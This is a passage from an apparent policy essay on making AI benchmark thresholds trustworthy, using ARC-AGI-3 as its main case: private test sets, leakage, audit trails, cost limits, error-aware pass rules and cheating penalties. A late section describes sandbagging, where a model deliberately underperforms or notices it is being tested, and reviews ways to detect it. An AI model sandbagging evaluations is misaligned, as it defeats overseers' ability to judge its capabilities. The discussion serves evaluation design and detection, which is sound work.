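ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games show developers what the test is like. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models. These run on the companies' servers, so each test sends the games to the company. The fully private games are for the contest, where entries run offline.

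ARC Prize requires companies to agree to keep no data from a test. It admits that some questions may leak anyway, and outsiders can't confirm that a company has deleted everything. The requirement can also leave a leading model without a score. ARC Prize declined to test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping data, and in September 2026 Willison noted that the model still had no published ARC-AGI-3 result.

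Hidden questions help less if they closely resemble the public ones, as ARC Prize believes they did in the first two versions of ARC-AGI. A developer can have a model write similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, for millions of puzzles if necessary. ARC's data represents colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had evidently seen plenty of ARC material, but that material is public, so this doesn't show that hidden puzzles leaked.

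For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones. This defeats a developer who copies only the public games, but one who invents a wide enough variety of games may still cover much of the private set. The earlier survey of 60 benchmarks found no sign that keeping a benchmark private delayed saturation, though only four of the 60 were private.

### What a gap between the sets reveals

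When ARC Prize selects an open-source submission for verification, it accepts the new score only if the public and semi-private scores are close enough.

| Version | Difficulty of the public set | Largest permitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Easier than the semi-private set | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About the same | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Harder than the semi-private set | 15 points |

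A public score far above the semi-private one suggests that someone fitted the system to the public tasks. A small gap is less informative, because practice on similar tasks raises both scores, as does general improvement.

The rule for ARC-AGI-3 also leaves a lot of room for tuning. Suppose an untuned system scores 50% on the public games and 60% on the easier semi-private ones. Its developer could raise the public score to 75% by tuning, and the 15-point gap would still be acceptable. The semi-private score would stay at 60%, so a threshold based on that score alone would be safe from this kind of tuning.

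ARC Prize also watches for a narrowing gap between the public and semi-private scores, which could mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking. This check works when the public score is normally higher. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expects the semi-private score to be higher, so a leak would widen the gap.

This depends on knowing which set is harder. In April, ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the private ones, but in its current policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

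The limit for ARC-AGI-2 has a different problem, which is noise. The public set has 120 tasks. If the semi-private set is about the same size, a system with a 50% chance of solving any task would get scores within 3 points of each other on the two sets only about 35% of the time. The limit doesn't apply to commercial models, but Claude Opus 5 would have missed it. At maximum effort, it solved at least 95% of the public tasks, according to ARC Prize's results page, but scored 90.4% on the semi-private set. Luck could explain a gap of that size.

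### Secrecy against outside checking

Keeping questions secret makes it harder to fit a model to them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Physicists could see PHYBench's questions and answer keys, so they could show that its grader was rejecting correct answers. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that ARC Prize publishes results for individual ARC-AGI-3 games only from the public set. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a score of 60% on the hidden games means partial success on most of them or complete success on some.

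Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions and answer keys, while making its design public, including what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its publisher keeps questions still in use secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than the SAT because a person forgets most of an exam, while an AI company's servers receive the full text of every question.

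Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a benchmark favours people with special access, and that designers should deal with leaks by adding new questions. Supporters of full secrecy care more about an uncontaminated score than about letting others reproduce it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that proprietary tests depend on their owners' continued goodwill.

Economists have studied a subtler kind of secrecy, which Truong and colleagues apply to benchmarks. The tester announces two possible sets of weights for a composite score and picks one at random after the developer has finished its work. The model in the earlier example, which averaged 80% despite scoring zero on memory storage, would score only 44% if memory storage counted for half of the total. That risk would give its developer a reason to work on memory. This method could suit a prize, but it would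 be hard to defend in a law because companies need to know which rules apply to them.

Truong and colleagues would also hide scoring thresholds. That can't work when a prize or a duty depends on the threshold. A practical compromise is to publish the threshold at the start and the questions after the benchmark is retired, so that outsiders can check past results.

### An audit trail for every score

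Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The publisher would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what they did to limit leaks and how uncertain the score is. If some questions are cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for those.

Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. OpenAI, for example, reported a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without explaining what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted.

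An owner can do most of this while keeping the questions private, by publishing the number of faulty questions and the reasons for removing them. Part of the review can also be automated. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI agent that inspects individual tasks for problems such as unstated software requirements. An owner could run a similar agent without showing the questions to rival developers.

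A threshold needs a record of the test run as well as of the benchmark. The International Network recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and version, the host, the settings and the exact version of the test code. The inputs contain the questions, so the owner of a private benchmark would have to show them to a trusted auditor instead of publishing them.

### Attempts and cost

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run rather than an average of several. This stops a developer from repeating the same test and keeping the best result, but it makes the score depend more on luck. The rule also applies to each configuration separately, and GPT-6 Astra's twelve published runs on the semi-private games each used a different one. A threshold should require the developer to name one configuration in advance, because otherwise the highest of the twelve scores will become the headline score.

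Developers also need questions on which to tune their prompts and settings. The International Network recommends tuning on one set of questions and calculating the final score on another, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and serious mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, which would be 100 to 150 questions on a 500-question benchmark. Scoring on 100 questions instead of 500 raises the usual margin of error at a score of 85% from about 3 points to 7, so a threshold needs a larger benchmark or a separate source of practice questions.

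ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000 and makes no exception for any version of the benchmark. A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* repeats the limit. Yet each of Astra's twelve runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791, and about $358,500 in total. The policy links to those results as an example.

The published results conflict with the published rule. The most likely explanation is that the limit is left over from the earlier versions, since ARC Prize was already applying it to ARC-AGI-1. By April 2026, ARC Prize expected a full ARC-AGI-3 test of a leading model to cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize should either raise the limit or list the more expensive runs separately. If testers can waive a limit when they choose, a company whose model barely fails may reasonably ask why it didn't get the same treatment.

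A cost limit can decide whether a model passes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. At a threshold of 85%, it would have passed only without the limit. A developer can also manipulate a limit in dollars, because ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, which the developer sets.

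ARC-AGI-3 has a second limit that doesn't depend on prices. ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times as many actions on a level as a typical person. The score for a level is roughly

(human actions / agent actions)²,

so an agent that slow would earn at most 4% for the level. ARC Prize therefore considers the effect on scores negligible. But if the limit ends the whole game, an agent that gets stuck on the second of five levels also loses the last three, which carry 80% of the game's weight.

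### A pass rule that allows for error

If the only rule is that a score must reach 85%, the system in the earlier example, with a true accuracy of 84%, passes a 500-question test about 29% of the time. A stricter rule allows for the uncertainty:

score − 1.645 × √(score × (1 − score) / n) ≥ 85%.

The left side is a lower limit that exceeds the system's true accuracy only about 5% of the time. With 500 questions, a system now has to get 438 right, or 87.6%. The system with a true accuracy of 84% would pass about 2% of the time, and one at 90% would pass about 97% of the time. The drawback is that a system just above the threshold, with a true accuracy of 87%, would fail more often than not.

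This rule is harder to meet when the private set is small. On 55 questions marked right or wrong, a system would need 51 correct answers, or 93%. Researchers can sometimes reduce the uncertainty without adding questions, and NIST has tested statistical models for this on results from 22 language models. A threshold for a composite score may also need a minimum score in each essential domain.

### When to retire the test

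ARC Prize plans to release a new version about once a year, so that models face fresh tasks as the old ones become exposed. It launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize. That schedule was too slow for ARC-AGI-3, on which leading models scored below 1% at launch and Astra reached 99.9% less than six months later.

A retirement date should therefore be a deadline, and the benchmark should be retired earlier if questions leak or several models approach the maximum score. The contract or law also has to provide for a successor. Otherwise, the obligation may lapse or the parties may argue over a test that no longer measures much. If the benchmark's owner can choose any successor, the owner can make the threshold much harder or easier to pass. One safeguard is to run the same systems on both tests and set the new pass mark so that roughly the same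 ones pass.

### What follows from a pass

A large reward for a single score makes cheating more attractive, so the penalty has to be large as well. Suppose a cheat wins a prize B unless the organisers detect it, which happens with probability q. Ignoring the cost of the attempt, cheating pays on average unless the penalty, on top of losing the prize, exceeds

B × (1 − q) / q.

To deter cheating for the $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 prize, the penalty would have to be equivalent to at least $6.3 million if the chance of detection were 10%, or $700,000 if it were 50%. ARC Prize's penalties are removing the result, announcing that it was invalid and banning the entrant, possibly permanently. These might deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but probably not a team that wants to win only once. Improving detection may be more practical than increasing the penalty, and requiring contestants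 to publish their code helps.

Another option is to make less depend on the score. A pass could trigger a fuller assessment, and the prize, contract or announcement would follow only if the system did well on that too.

### Thresholds that reward a low score

A developer may prefer to fail a threshold when passing it brings duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, asks developers to define levels of risk in advance and describe the safeguards they would need at each level. A developer whose model appears to fall below a level avoids the cost of that level's safeguards.

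The experts who led the drafting also wanted the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and expected the Act's threshold for training computation to cover hundreds of models within a few years. A capability threshold could better identify the most advanced models, but it is easier to avoid. To stay below a limit on computation, a developer has to train a smaller model or misreport the figure, whereas a bad prompt may be enough to lower a benchmark score.

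Rules against inflated scores make this problem worse. A single attempt, no tools, a low spending limit and a margin for error all make a high score harder to get, so they help a developer who wants a low one. When a threshold triggers a duty, the tester should look for the best performance that a capable user could get from the model. The margin for error should also be reversed, so that the duty applies unless the model is reliably below the threshold. With 500 questions and a threshold of 85%, a model would then have to score 82% or less to avoid the duty.

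According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the European code requires developers to use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's full ability, such as more computing time, better scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning. They must also minimise deception by the model during the test.

The second requirement guards against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. Psychologists use multiple-choice questions to check for faked memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 15 or less would happen by luck only about 1% of the time, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

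*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that checking for below-chance scores doesn't transfer well to small language models. When told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always picks the first option will score about 25%, the same as random guessing. The check would also miss a more capable model that aimed for 84% on a test with a threshold of 85%.

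*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for sandbagging that needs only the model's behaviour, but the setting is highly simplified. For now, testers have to combine several checks. They can fine-tune the model briefly on similar questions and see whether its score jumps, or compare the result with its scores on related tests whose results trigger no duties. They can also search its written reasoning for signs that it detected the test, although the International Network warns that a model may do so without writing it down.

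### A sample clause

A clause for a prize, where developers want a high score, might read as follows.

> Each developer may enter one publicly available model every six months, declaring its scaffold, tools and settings in advance. An independent tester will run it three times on at least 500 unpublished questions, with no web access and a spending limit of $50,000 per run. The developer may not keep any test data. Answers obtained by prohibited shortcuts count as wrong. The system passes if the lower 95% confidence limit of its average score is at least 85%. The tester will publish the settings, costs, all three scores and an audit of the questions. Breaking these rules voids the pass. The threshold expires after twelve months, or once three developers' systems exceed 95%.

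The tester should calculate the confidence limit from the number of questions, not the number of attempts, because three attempts at the same 500 questions give less information than one attempt at 1,500 different questions.

| Form of inflation | What the clause blocks | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Luck and selection | Choosing the best run or configuration after the test | A small chance of a lucky pass, twice a year |
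| Leaked answers | Published questions and web searches | Data that a company secretly keeps |
| Practice on the same kind of task | Nothing | All of it |
| Scaffold | Undisclosed or very expensive scaffolds | A declared scaffold built for this test |
| Shortcuts during the test | Those the tester detects | Those the tester misses |
| Faulty questions | Faults found in the audit | Faults outsiders can't look for until the questions are public |
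| Strong domains covering for weak ones | Nothing | All of it, unless the clause sets minimums |

Unequal practice is the most important gap. Giving every model the same practice first would narrow it, but most leading developers don't release the weights this requires. The organisers could instead keep the type of task secret until the day of the test. Developers would then have to prepare for a wide range of tasks, which is much closer to making a model generally capable. But each type of task can be kept secret for only one round, so the organisers would need a new one every time.
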